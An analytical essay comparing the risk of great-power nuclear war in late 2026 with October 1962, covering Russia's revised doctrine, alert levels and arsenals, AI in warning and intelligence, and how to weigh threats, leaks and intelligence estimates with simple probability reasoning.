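| Attack through the air | No separate clause | Reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies | The same, or reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border |
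| Use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Against Russia or its allies | The same | Also against Russian forces and facilities abroad |

The change in the first row matters most, because losing a province harms a country's territorial integrity even if it doesn't threaten the country's existence. Russia also claims Crimea and four other Ukrainian regions as its own, so Moscow could see a successful Ukrainian offensive there as a threat to Russian territory. Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, doubts that the new wording strengthens the case for using nuclear weapons to hold land that almost no other country recognises as Russian.

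The looser formula has a precedent in the doctrine of 2000, which allowed a nuclear response to large-scale conventional aggression in situations "critical to the national security" of Russia. The stricter test, whether the state's existence is threatened, dates only from 2010. Neither the looser formula nor the 2000 doctrine defines "critical". Savenko (2026) notes on the Russian site Pronedra that the published decree has no numerical scale, so no count of incidents or amount of damage would settle whether a threat had become critical.

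The clause on joint attacks is plainly aimed at Ukraine and its Western suppliers, but many headlines overstated its effect. It is listed under the principles of deterrence, not the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Russia is warning NATO governments that it may hold them responsible for a Ukrainian attack, but the attack would still have to meet one of those conditions. The idea goes back to at least 1995, when Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons against states without them, except in response to attacks carried out in association or alliance with a nuclear power.

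The clause on mass air attack is the most broadly worded of all. It covers drones, which Ukraine sends across the border in large numbers, and sets no figure for what counts as "massive". Unlike the condition on conventional aggression, it does not require a critical threat. It is probably meant to deter a surprise conventional attack on Russia's command posts and nuclear forces, but its wording covers much more than that.

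The 2024 text also has a longer list of military dangers, including large exercises near the border, the blocking of vital transport links and attacks on sites where damage could cause an environmental disaster. Russia says it wants to deter these dangers but does not list them as grounds for nuclear use. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, blurred this distinction in a legal journal in November 2026. According to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, he wrote that a mass conventional air attack capable of causing such disasters in effect raised the question of using nuclear weapons pre-emptively. He justified a preventive strike by a threat to the state's existence, which is the old test, or by "unacceptable damage", which is in neither the old nor the new conditions.

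Medvedev also wrote that the president is "not only entitled but obliged" to use nuclear weapons in the circumstances the doctrine describes, as the newspaper Kommersant reported. The decree contains no such obligation. In it, Russia "reserves the right" to use them, calls their use "an extreme and compelled measure" and leaves the decision to the president. Kommersant also reported that Putin, Trump and Xi had adopted a declaration at that month's Asia-Pacific summit banning the use of nuclear weapons in any circumstances. If the declaration was worded that way, Russia had two incompatible declaratory policies by the end of November.

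### A lower threshold or a message

Most Western analysts agreed in 2024 that Russia had lowered its declared threshold for using nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about what that meant for its actual threshold. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* described a deliberate strategy of intimidating Ukraine's Western partners and a shift to "offensive nuclear deterrence". The Polish Institute of International Affairs also expected Moscow to play on Western fears, but its *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* saw no increased danger of nuclear use in the current war. The defence intelligence company Janes thought the changes were very likely meant to communicate a lower threshold, which leaves open whether Russia had actually become readier to use nuclear weapons.

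Several events since then have come close to the new conditions, and some arguably met them. On the day Putin signed the decree, Ukraine fired American ATACMS ballistic missiles into Russia's Bryansk region. Ukrainian troops held part of the Kursk region from that August until the following spring. In March 2025 Russia reported shooting down 337 drones in one night. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones smuggled into Russia on lorries damaged nuclear-capable bombers at several airfields. That attack was relevant to another condition, which covers attacks on military infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response. Russia answered all of these with conventional weapons, including a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, which it fired at the city of Dnipro two days after the ATACMS strike.

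This record is strong evidence against the view that the doctrine is a tripwire, but very little evidence against a moderate increase in risk. If each of these four events had carried a 90% chance of a nuclear response, the chance of getting through all four without one would have been one in 10,000. If the new doctrine had instead raised the chance from almost nothing to 2% per event, the chance of getting through all four would still have been 92%.

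They also came at times when Russia was not losing the war. According to Savenko, Putin said in May 2025 that there had been no need to use nuclear weapons and that he hoped there would be none. Medvedev gave the same reason eighteen months later. A collapse of the Russian front or the imminent loss of Crimea would be a different test. Russia came closest to that in autumn 2022, when its troops were retreating and the stricter wording still applied. Podvig says it is not known for certain whether Moscow was considering nuclear use then.

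Podvig argues that Russia's doctrine restrained it in 2022. When foreign governments objected to Russia's nuclear rhetoric, Russian officials pointed to the doctrine's restrictive conditions to show that they had no plans to use nuclear weapons, and others could then judge them by those conditions. He takes the 2024 revision as a sign that the Russian leadership understood how weak its legal case had been. If he is right, Russia has since removed part of that restraint. His wider conclusion that nuclear weapons are "essentially unusable" goes too far, since Russia has not yet faced the kind of defeat in which it would be most tempted to use them.

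### Forces on alert in October 1962

American forces went to DEFCON 3, on a scale from 5 (peacetime) to 1 (war), as Kennedy spoke to the nation on 22 October. Two days later Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, moved to DEFCON 2, the highest level any American nuclear force is known to have reached. It kept more than sixty nuclear-armed B-52 bombers in the air around the clock and scattered its medium bombers among civilian airports. Its commander, General Thomas Power, gave his crews instructions in plain speech instead of code, apparently on his own initiative, so that the Soviets could listen.

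The alert made a surprise attack on the bombers less likely to succeed, but it also risked accidents involving armed aircraft and tired crews. Routine operations continued during the alert. On 26 October the air force test-fired an Atlas missile from Vandenberg in California, as scheduled before the crisis, even though it had put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base. Soviet observers who knew about the warheads but not the schedule would have had reason to worry.

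Khrushchev raised the readiness of his forces too, but he had much less to put on alert. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen intercontinental missiles, many slow to prepare, and did not keep armed bombers in the air. This made a mistaken Soviet launch less likely than an American one. It also meant the United States might have destroyed most of the Soviet long-range force on the ground, and both sides knew it. Generals on both sides could see this as a reason to fire early, the Americans to destroy the Soviet missiles and the Soviets to use them before they were lost.

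In 1961 the president effectively had one plan for general nuclear war, a huge attack on the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. A revised plan took effect in August 1962, although writers on the crisis often describe the earlier one as the plan Kennedy had that October. The revised plan let him hold back attacks on particular countries and, at least in principle, on cities, but even its smallest options would have killed millions of people. Bernstein gives a figure of 3,000 weapons for a first salvo.

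The president's control over these forces was weaker than the public thought. Dwight Eisenhower had secretly given several senior commanders permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington, and Kennedy left the arrangement in place. McGeorge Bundy had warned him in January 1961 that a commander facing a large Soviet attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president.

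Coded locks could have made unauthorized use harder, but few weapons had them. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks, later known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, but the work had barely begun by October. On 22 October, worried about the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, he had the Joint Chiefs order the American custodians to destroy or disable the missiles if anyone tried to fire them without his permission. The Soviet weapons in Cuba and on the submarines had no coded locks either, so Moscow depended on its officers to obey.

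### The arsenals of 2026

Nothing publicly known about the war in Ukraine resembles the American alert of 1962. The US Air Force stopped flying bombers on armed alert in 1968, after a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland, and it took its bombers off ground alert in 1991. Three days into the invasion of Ukraine, Putin ordered his strategic forces to a higher degree of readiness, but the main visible result was more staff at command posts. American officials said they saw no unusual movement of weapons.

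More missiles are ready to launch on an ordinary day now than on an ordinary day in 1962, although the alerts at the peak of the crisis were much more dangerous than today's. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated in 2025 that about 2,100 warheads on ballistic missiles were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. Crews could launch many of these within minutes. In 1962 most American weapons were on bombers, which took hours to reach their targets and which a president could call back.

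SIPRI's figures for 2026 show fewer nuclear weapons but more of them ready for use. Gulf News' *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* reports that about 9,745 of the world's 12,187 warheads are in military stockpiles, and the rest await dismantling. The United States and Russia own about 83% of the total. Governments are moving warheads out of storage and onto missiles and aircraft, and SIPRI expects the long decline in overall numbers to reverse. Its director, Karim Haggag, said that nuclear dangers were rising despite the lower number of weapons.

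He may well be right about recent years, but the size of an arsenal affects how many people a war could kill much more than it affects the chance that one starts. Fewer warheads could even make a crisis less stable if one side thought it could destroy all of the other's, though neither Washington nor Moscow can think that while the other has missile submarines at sea. In this respect, each has less reason to strike first than it did in 1962.

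#### Smaller weapons and more options

People who call today's arsenals more usable usually mean low-yield weapons. The United States already has the B61-12 bomb and the W76-2, a less powerful warhead for submarine missiles, and its navy plans to field a nuclear cruise missile by 2032. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), a Pentagon review will recommend further limited options. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, said in August that he wanted "rationally employable" options that had a chance of managing escalation. American declaratory policy would stay the same even though the posture would change.

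Colby argues that a president who can choose only between doing nothing and risking a catastrophe out of proportion to the dispute will probably do nothing. An opponent who expects this may use a small nuclear weapon first. In Colby's view, having a limited reply available makes the American threat easier to believe and gives the opponent less reason to try. Joe Cirincione, a long-standing critic of American nuclear policy, answers in *Pentagon's secret plan* (2026) that the review would give the president more ways to start a nuclear war and revive the battlefield thinking of the 1950s.

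The two men disagree mainly about whether a nuclear war could stay limited. If it could, Colby's options might make the first nuclear shot less likely and the consequences smaller, but otherwise they would make it easier to start a war nobody could stop. But Cirincione's historical comparison limits what his argument can show about 1962. Today's arsenals may be more usable than those of 2010, but they are hardly more usable than those of 1962, when the United States had thousands of battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe and had just introduced the Davy Crockett, a gun that a few soldiers could use to fire a nuclear warhead about two to four kilometres.

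#### Belarus, the Baltic states and China

Russia moved nuclear weapons into Belarus in 2023 and 2024, placing them on an ally's territory close to its opponents, as the Soviet Union did in Cuba. The missiles in Cuba greatly increased the number of Soviet warheads that could reach the United States, whereas Russia could already reach the same European targets from its own soil. The 2024 decree puts weapons outside Russia under the same central command as the rest, so Belarus should not be able to use them alone. The main new danger is that fighting near the border could threaten the storage sites and pressure Moscow to move or use the weapons.

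Höller (2026) reported in *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* that the United States was talking to allies about basing nuclear weapons in more countries, with Poland and the Baltic states among the candidates, but that an agreement was not imminent. In mid-September Lithuania's parliament backed dropping the constitutional ban on nuclear weapons. Britain then proposed extending its nuclear protection to the Baltic and Nordic countries, mostly with submarines and independently of NATO. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, said on 30 September that Latvian law posed no obstacle to hosting nuclear weapons but that no specific talks were under way, according to Meduza.

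Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, had presented an earlier statement by Rinkēvičs as a sign of unprecedented NATO activity near the border. The 2024 decree also lists nuclear deployments in non-nuclear states as a danger that Russia wants to deter, although Russia has itself made such a deployment in Belarus. If NATO did send nuclear weapons to the Baltic states, they would probably be bombs carried by aircraft, which are slower than missiles but would be based within a few hundred kilometres of St Petersburg. Kennedy discovered the missiles in Cuba when they were nearly ready, but the Baltic proposals have been public for months, so Moscow has had time to object and both sides have time to bargain.

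SIPRI now estimates that China has 620 warheads and could have as many intercontinental missiles as the United States or Russia by 2030. Even with 1,000 warheads, it would have only about a quarter of either country's stockpile. The build-up could make a war over Taiwan less likely, because American leaders would have more to fear from one. Colby himself said that since both countries had nuclear weapons, neither could "absolutely dominate". But the build-up could also make Beijing more confident that it could fight a conventional war without facing a nuclear threat.

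Some American strategists want more deployed warheads so that the United States could deter Russia and China at once, while opponents expect both countries to add warheads in response. No treaty has prevented such an increase since New START expired. The Arms Control Association reports that Congress has already paid to reopen missile tubes on submarines and ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on land-based missiles. These steps use existing launchers, so they could be much faster than building new ones.

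Locks and command systems have improved greatly since 1962, at least on the American side. Russia, China and Pakistan keep mostly secret how much authority they would give commanders in a war and how their locks work. Better locks prevent a frightened captain or a rogue crew from starting a war, but they don't constrain the American president, who can still order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent.

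### Time to decide

Kennedy debated his response to the Soviet missile deployment in secret for six days, which gave him time to move from favoring bombing to choosing a blockade. A president today could also take six days over such a discovery, but would have more trouble keeping it secret, because commercial satellites photograph missile sites and the news would spread within hours. A president facing an apparent missile attack would have only minutes to respond, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive and a submarine's missile can take less.

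In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that artificial intelligence could make the pressure worse even if no machine is allowed to launch a weapon. Warnings, images and reports can now arrive faster than people can digest them. In one hypothetical case, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation for an attack. More accurate information would not necessarily help, they argue, because people respond poorly to very large numbers of deaths even when the figures are right. Their evidence comes from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a set of survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Of those offered a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and end a war, 31.6% preferred it to continued ground fighting. When the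 strike would kill two million, 27.6% still did. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but 40% now chose one of the two. This is a reason to worry about Colby's longer menu of options, because a terrible choice can look moderate beside a worse one. But the participants were members of the public with no advisers and nothing at stake, and the experiments did not test whether AI makes such errors more common.

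In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle (2026) recounts the incident in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, drawing on a CNN report, and writes that it could have led to human extinction. That would have required the Americans to board the ship, China to respond with force, and the clash to become a nuclear war. Nothing in the account suggests that the last two steps were likely. The incident is good evidence that AI can introduce a false premise at the start of a crisis, but not of how the crisis would then develop.

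The same technology could also prevent false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is really a missile, and systems that could recognise a faulty sensor. This would help, because technical failures have caused several false alarms. However, a system that identifies a launch correctly may still lack the political context needed to tell a test from an attack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that peacetime data may be a poor guide to a crisis, and there is very little data from nuclear crises to train on.

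Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. The agreement covers decisions made by machines, but Slovic and Lin worry about a person relying on information from machines to decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is meant as a reply to fears of AI, but its title comes close to Slovic and Lin's point.

### Why the factors do not add up to a total

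The table below compares the present with October 1962 and with 2010, when the United States and Russia signed New START. "Up" marks a change that probably makes great-power nuclear war more likely, and "down" marks one that probably makes it less likely.

| Factor | October 1962 | Late 2026 | Since October 1962 | Since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Bombers in the air at DEFCON 2 | No comparable alert known; many missiles always ready | Down | Little change |
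| Locks and delegation | Few locks; some commanders authorised in advance | Better locks; wartime delegation mostly secret | Down | Little change |
| Temptation to strike first | Soviet long-range force small and exposed | American and Russian submarines would survive | Down | Little change |
| Number of warheads | About 30,000 | 12,187 | Less harm; effect on probability unclear | Less harm; effect on probability unclear |
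| Battlefield and low-yield weapons | Thousands in Europe | Far fewer, with new types planned | Probably down | Both ways |
| Weapons near an opponent's border | Cuba, Turkey | Belarus; Baltic proposals under discussion | Down so far | Up |
| Limits on strategic arms | None | None since February | No change | Up |
| China's arsenal | None | 620 warheads and growing | Both ways | Both ways |
| Russia's declared conditions | No comparable published text | Wider than in 2010 | Both ways | Both ways |
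| Time to decide | Bombers took hours; advisers met in secret for days | Missiles take half an hour or less; secrets are harder to keep | Up | Slightly up |
| AI in warning and intelligence | None | Fewer false alarms possible, and new errors | Both ways | Both ways |

Most of the clear improvements are relative to 1962, while most of the clear deterioration has happened since 2010. Someone who worked on arms control in 2010 has good reason to think that things have become much worse, but that does not show they are worse than at the height of the Cuban crisis.

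Counting the table's entries is a poor way to judge whether the risk is higher now, because it gives every factor the same weight and the result depends on how finely the factors are divided. Separate rows for locks and delegation would make 1962 look worse, while separate rows for low-yield bombs and cruise missiles might make the present look worse. The table also leaves out the war in Ukraine, which is not a matter of doctrine or posture but could outweigh all the factors listed.

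A better method would give each factor a multiplier for its effect on the hazard rate. A factor that halves the risk gets 0.5 and one that doubles it gets 2. If the factors act independently, the hazard now, as a multiple of the hazard in October 1962, is:

H(2026) / H(1962) = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

People could agree on whether each of four factors raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war and still reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is higher now than in 1962. In an example with invented ranges, lower alert levels multiply the 1962 risk by 0.1 to 0.5, better locks on weapons by 0.5 to 0.9, shorter decision times by 1.2 to 4, and China's arsenal by 1.1 to 2.5. The lowest values give a present risk about one-fifteenth of that in 1962, and the highest give one four and a half times as great.

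The factors also interact. A short decision time matters much more when forces are on high alert, and a good lock on a weapon helps only against someone without the codes. Engineers can estimate such effects for aircraft from records of many flights and some crashes, but no comparable record exists for great-power nuclear wars. An expert can choose the multipliers by judgement, but the total is then no better supported than that judgement.

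## What threats, leaks and intelligence reports reveal

Outsiders cannot observe the Kremlin's deliberations, so they estimate the chance of nuclear use partly from Russian officials' statements, American intelligence intercepts and satellite images. How much a signal should change their estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the signal would be if a government were preparing to use nuclear weapons than if it were not. A signal with a ratio of 1 is equally probable in both cases, so it should not change the estimate, however frightening it sounds.

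### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without penalty, whether or not it is true. Putin's statement in September 2022 that his readiness to use all available means was "not a bluff" is a good example, since a bluffer would have said the same. Cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides want the same thing. Two ships' captains who both want to avoid a collision, for instance, have good reason to believe each other about which way they are turning. A government trying to frighten another into backing down has no such common interest.

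A costly signal is one that a bluffer would be unlikely to send, because it involves a sacrifice or a risk. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds in 1997. A government can make the sacrifice immediately, for example by moving an army, or it can tie its own hands by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Kennedy tied his hands when he demanded on television that the missiles leave Cuba, two weeks before congressional elections. Putin faces no serious rival at the polls and controls the main television channels, so he can drop a threat with much less political damage.

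Actions with serious downsides for a leader can also reveal little about his nuclear intentions. That same September, Putin called up 300,000 reservists and declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. Both steps had serious downsides for him and were good evidence that he would go on fighting, but they showed much less about whether he would use a nuclear weapon.

A threat to start a nuclear war with another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way round this, "the threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose a government considers nuclear war 1,000 times as bad as losing a dispute. It would never choose war over defeat, but it would accept a risk of war of up to 1 in 1,000 if that were certain to save it from defeat, or up to 1 in 2,000 if the opponent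 had only an even chance of giving way. A leader can therefore credibly threaten to start something that might get out of hand.

The quarantine of Cuba worked partly because Kennedy put destroyers where a clash was possible and left Khrushchev to decide whether to risk one. He did not threaten to fire at Moscow if the ships kept coming. Opponents take a threat like the quarantine seriously because the danger is real, so the most convincing signals also add the most to the risk, much more than speeches do.

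### Autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through the Russian lines in the Kharkiv region and retook most of it within two weeks. Putin announced a call-up of reservists on 21 September. On 30 September he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions and said that the United States had set a precedent by using nuclear weapons against Japan. By then Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said publicly that Washington had warned Moscow of "catastrophic consequences" if Russia used nuclear weapons.

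Meanwhile, American intelligence was listening to Russian officers. Cooper, Barnes and Schmitt reported in the New York Times on 2 November 2022 that senior commanders, without Putin, had discussed when and how Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and that the intelligence had circulated in Washington in mid-October. David Sanger's *Biden's Armageddon Moment* (2024) added that some of the talk was loose chatter, but some involved the units that would have to move or deploy the weapons. According to Adam Entous's *The Partnership* (2025), one of the speakers was General Sergei Surovikin, the Russian commander in Ukraine, who spoke of using tactical nuclear weapons to stop the Ukrainians from crossing the Dnipro and heading for Crimea.

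Overheard conversations are usually better evidence than speeches because the speakers aren't trying to impress the listener. But planning for nuclear use is part of an officer's job in a nuclear-armed state, and these officers would probably have discussed it more as the front gave way, whatever Putin intended. They may also have guessed that the Americans were listening and wanted them to hear, as General Power wanted the Soviets to hear him in October 1962.

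Biden told donors at a fundraising event in New York on 6 October that Putin was "not joking" and that using a tactical nuclear weapon would probably end in Armageddon. The next day the White House said it saw no reason to change the posture of American nuclear forces. This suggests that officials did not expect an attack within days, though they may also have wanted to avoid alarming Moscow.

On 21 October the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu. Bob Woodward writes in *War* (2024) that Austin threatened to reconsider every restraint the United States had observed in Ukraine if Russia used a nuclear weapon. Two days later Shoigu called Austin and the British, French and Turkish defence ministers and told them that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. The United States, Britain and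 France rejected the claim as transparently false, and many Western officials feared that Russia was preparing a pretext. Ukraine invited inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who visited three sites and found no sign of such work.

The United States also sought help from governments that Putin might listen to. Jim Sciutto reported for CNN in March 2024 that American officials thought China and India had helped to avert a nuclear attack. India's defence minister told Shoigu on 26 October 2022 that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. On 4 November, Xi Jinping spoke out against the use or threat of nuclear weapons while hosting the German chancellor in Beijing. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said he had reason to believe that China had also told Russia directly not to use them.

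By then the tension was easing. Putin said on 27 October that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense. On 9 November Shoigu ordered his troops out of the city of Kherson, and within two days about 30,000 of them had crossed to the far bank of the Dnipro. Six weeks earlier, Putin had declared the city, a regional capital, to be Russian for ever. The annexation had therefore not committed him to defending all his new territory with nuclear weapons, which some people had feared it would.

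### What the 50% estimate meant

The 50% chance of Russian nuclear use that autumn, widely attributed to American agencies, was conditional, and accounts differ on the condition. Entous writes that the agencies had estimated the chance at 5 to 10%, and that they raised it to 50% in the event that the Russian lines in the south collapsed. Sanger writes that the chance might reach 50% or more if the Ukrainians broke the southern defences and looked likely to retake Crimea. Bunn also makes a threat to Crimea the condition. Sciutto gives no percentage but describes the fear that Ukraine would surround the Russian troops at Kherson. Many news stories about Woodward's book left out the condition and said that the White House had seen a 50% chance.

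Leaving out the condition changes the estimate a great deal. The total chance of nuclear use is:

P(use) = P(collapse) × P(use, if collapse) + P(no collapse) × P(use, if no collapse)

If a Russian collapse was 20% likely, the risk of nuclear use following a collapse was 20% × 50% = 10%. A 1% chance of nuclear use without a collapse would add 80% × 1% = 0.8%. If the 50% applied only to collapses that put Crimea in danger, and only half of the possible collapses would have done so, the 10% falls to 5%.

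None of these accounts gives an official estimate of how likely the collapse was. Blinken told the Financial Times in January 2025 that even a rise in risk from 5% to 15% would have been extremely serious, though he may have meant those figures only as an illustration. An overall risk of 15% would fit the 50% estimate if the collapse had a 30% chance of happening.

The comparison between autumn 2022 and October 1962 also depends on how likely a nuclear detonation in Ukraine was to spread into a nuclear war between great powers. If the chance of use was 10% and the chance of spreading was also 10%, the risk of such a war was 1%, the same as McGeorge Bundy's estimate for the Cuban crisis. If any use would almost certainly have spread, as Moniz and Nunn believed, the risk was close to 10%. That is still well below the odds of war that Kennedy gave, though he did not say the war would be nuclear.

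The estimate was never tested, because the Russians left Kherson in fairly good order, the southern front held, and Ukraine did not reach Crimea. The absence of a nuclear attack therefore does not show whether the chance of one after a collapse was 50% or 5%.

### What Moscow denied and nobody can check

After the New York Times report in November 2022, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, accused the Western media of deliberately playing up the subject of nuclear weapons. In March 2024 Putin told a Russian television interviewer that there had never been a need to use them in Ukraine. These denials are weak evidence because Russia would have made them whether or not it had considered using nuclear weapons.

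The American account is also hard to check. The United States has not explained how analysts reached their 50% estimate, and it has not published the intercepts, so outsiders cannot judge whether the officers were drawing up plans, complaining or carrying out an instruction from above. China has not disclosed what Xi told Putin in private. The most detailed accounts all rely heavily on Biden administration officials, many of them anonymous. Critics had accused those officials of giving Ukraine weapons too slowly for fear of escalation, so the officials had a reason to show that the danger had been real. When several journalists confirm the story with the same small group, they add little new evidence.

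Even so, the officials acted as though they were worried. They planned for a nuclear strike, made difficult telephone calls and asked China, a rival, for help. William Burns, the CIA director, went to Ankara on 14 November 2022 to warn Sergei Naryshkin, his Russian counterpart, about the consequences of using nuclear weapons. In 2024 Burns said there had been "a genuine risk" in autumn 2022, though he also argued that the West should not let Russia intimidate it. American leaders were therefore very likely sincere in their fear. It is less certain that they were right to be afraid, because their fear is only indirect evidence of what Putin intended.

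The best counterevidence is that the Americans saw no nuclear weapons being moved. Russia keeps most of its tactical warheads in storage, and would have had to move one to a unit that could fire it. But one official told Sciutto that the United States could not be certain of noticing Russia prepare a single small weapon.

### How far a signal should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much such signals matter. It is easiest to use with odds:

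odds after the signal = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%. A ratio of 20 raises them to 20 to 99, or about 17%.

The table applies this to the idea that Russia is seriously preparing to use a nuclear weapon in the coming months, with a starting probability of 1%. All the probabilities are invented.

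| Signal | Chance of seeing it if Russia is preparing | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official warns publicly of nuclear war | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| Putin privately promises not to use nuclear weapons | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 0.8% |
| Officers are overheard discussing nuclear use | 80% | 20% | 4 | 3.9% |
| Warheads are seen leaving storage | 60% | 3% | 20 | 17% |
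| No warheads are seen leaving storage | 40% | 97% | 0.41 | 0.4% |

The public warning barely changes the estimate because Russian officials give so many in ordinary months. Seeing no warheads move should lower the estimate, but by less than seeing some move would raise it, because preparations might go unnoticed. With these numbers, overheard talk without visible warhead movement, as in autumn 2022, would raise the probability from 1% to about 1.6%.

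That last step multiplies the two ratios, which is correct only if the signals are independent. Counting repetition as new evidence can greatly exaggerate the result. If five officials each gave a warning with a ratio of 2, multiplying would give a ratio of 32 and raise a probability of 1% to 24%. But if all five were following the same instructions, their warnings would provide hardly more evidence than one.

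The probability after a signal also depends on the starting probability. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises an estimate of 10% to about 31%, but raises an estimate of 0.1% only to about 0.4%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong a signal is and still disagree about whether to be alarmed.

### The warnings and assurances of late 2026

Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's representative at the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, a forum that also includes the NATO countries, made headlines on 26 November 2026 by warning that nuclear war was "inching closer". He was objecting to Freedom Shield 2026, a German-led exercise in Lithuania. Lemon reports that he described it as part of preparations to seize Kaliningrad and a rehearsal of "a direct path to nuclear war with Russia". The Lithuanian military said the exercise was meant to improve readiness and planning.

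The Russian broadcaster Vesti added that the troops were practising how to reopen the Suwałki corridor, the strip of Polish and Lithuanian territory between Kaliningrad and Belarus. NATO would need to reopen the corridor only if it had been closed, so this detail fits a defensive plan better than Polyansky's description does. He could still be right that Russian generals find such manoeuvres threatening, since the same troops could cut off Kaliningrad.

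Polyansky had made similar statements all autumn. On 1 October he complained of a creeping spread of nuclear threats in Europe, RIA Novosti reported. Two weeks later, during NATO's yearly nuclear exercise, he spoke of the risk of a direct nuclear conflict and said that Russia had to prepare a military response, according to Vesti. On 29 October he said that a direct clash with NATO was getting closer every day, the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva reported. On 20 November he warned that Russia would retaliate if countries near its borders lifted their restrictions on hosting nuclear weapons, according to Sputnik's *Russia Warns of Response* (2026).

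It is hard to infer much from any one of five such statements made in eight weeks. Two were responses to scheduled military exercises, which Polyansky would probably have objected to in a calm year too. The statement of 20 November is the most useful because it includes a condition that other governments can influence, but "retaliate" could mean anything from a diplomatic protest to moving missiles.

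Jared Kushner's account of Putin's intentions was more reassuring. In the interview released on 25 November, he said that Putin had "agreed not to use nuclear weapons" and had assured the Americans that he had no intention of doing so. The Ukrainian news agency UNN noted that Kushner did not specify when or in what form Putin had done this. The word "agreed" suggests a commitment, but Putin's intention could change with the situation at the front. But Kushner also said in the interview, according to Kommersant, that the conflict had in effect become a proxy war and that "a small miscalculation" would be enough for a major escalation.

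Putin wanted better relations with Washington, so he had good reason to give this assurance whether or not he meant it. Russian officials denied planning to invade Ukraine until shortly before the invasion in February 2022. In October 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy at the White House that Soviet help to Cuba was purely defensive, two days after Kennedy had learned about the missiles. A promise made personally to Trump's envoys is slightly more credible than one made in a speech, because breaking it would anger a president Putin has tried hard to win over. But if Putin were losing Crimea, he might have more pressing concerns than Trump's anger.

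The peace declaration that Putin, Trump and Xi signed in November is no firmer. Kommersant described the relevant clause as one on the inadmissibility of nuclear war, which is weaker than the ban on any use of nuclear weapons that it had reported elsewhere. Russia and the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council had already declared on 3 January 2022 that nuclear war "must never be fought". Seven weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats.

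Polyansky's alarm and Putin's assurance appeared within a day of each other, but they could reflect the same view of the danger. Moscow wanted European governments to stop supporting Ukraine and the American government to keep negotiating. Frightening the Europeans and reassuring the Americans would serve both aims.

### The call that London and Paris deny

On 1 December 2026, an anonymous user of the blogging site Medium posted a purported transcript of a phone call between the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. In it, the two leaders supposedly agreed on 16 October to keep Ukraine fighting until at least 2029 and to deprive Russia of Kaliningrad and Crimea.

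Meduza (2026) traced how the purported transcript of a call between Macron and Burnham spread. An account with 16 followers published it in Japanese with an English translation, as its only post. At about 9 p.m. Moscow time on 2 December, two prominent pro-war writers on Telegram mentioned it within minutes of each other. Russian state news agencies followed immediately, and by 9.27 p.m. the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman had condemned the two leaders' chauvinism. *Russian state media and officials amplify dubious Macron-Burnham call transcript* (Lisova, 2026) reported that the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske had found grammatical mistakes in both the Japanese and the English.

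On 3 December Peskov said the conversation showed that the two men were "essentially planning a nuclear war with Russia", according to RIA Novosti. The agency's own summary of the call includes talk of prolonging the war, seizing Kaliningrad and Crimea, and cutting Russia off from the Mediterranean, but no plan for a nuclear attack. Peskov may have reasoned that any attempt to take Kaliningrad would lead to nuclear war. That would be a fair warning, but it would not show that anyone had planned a nuclear war.

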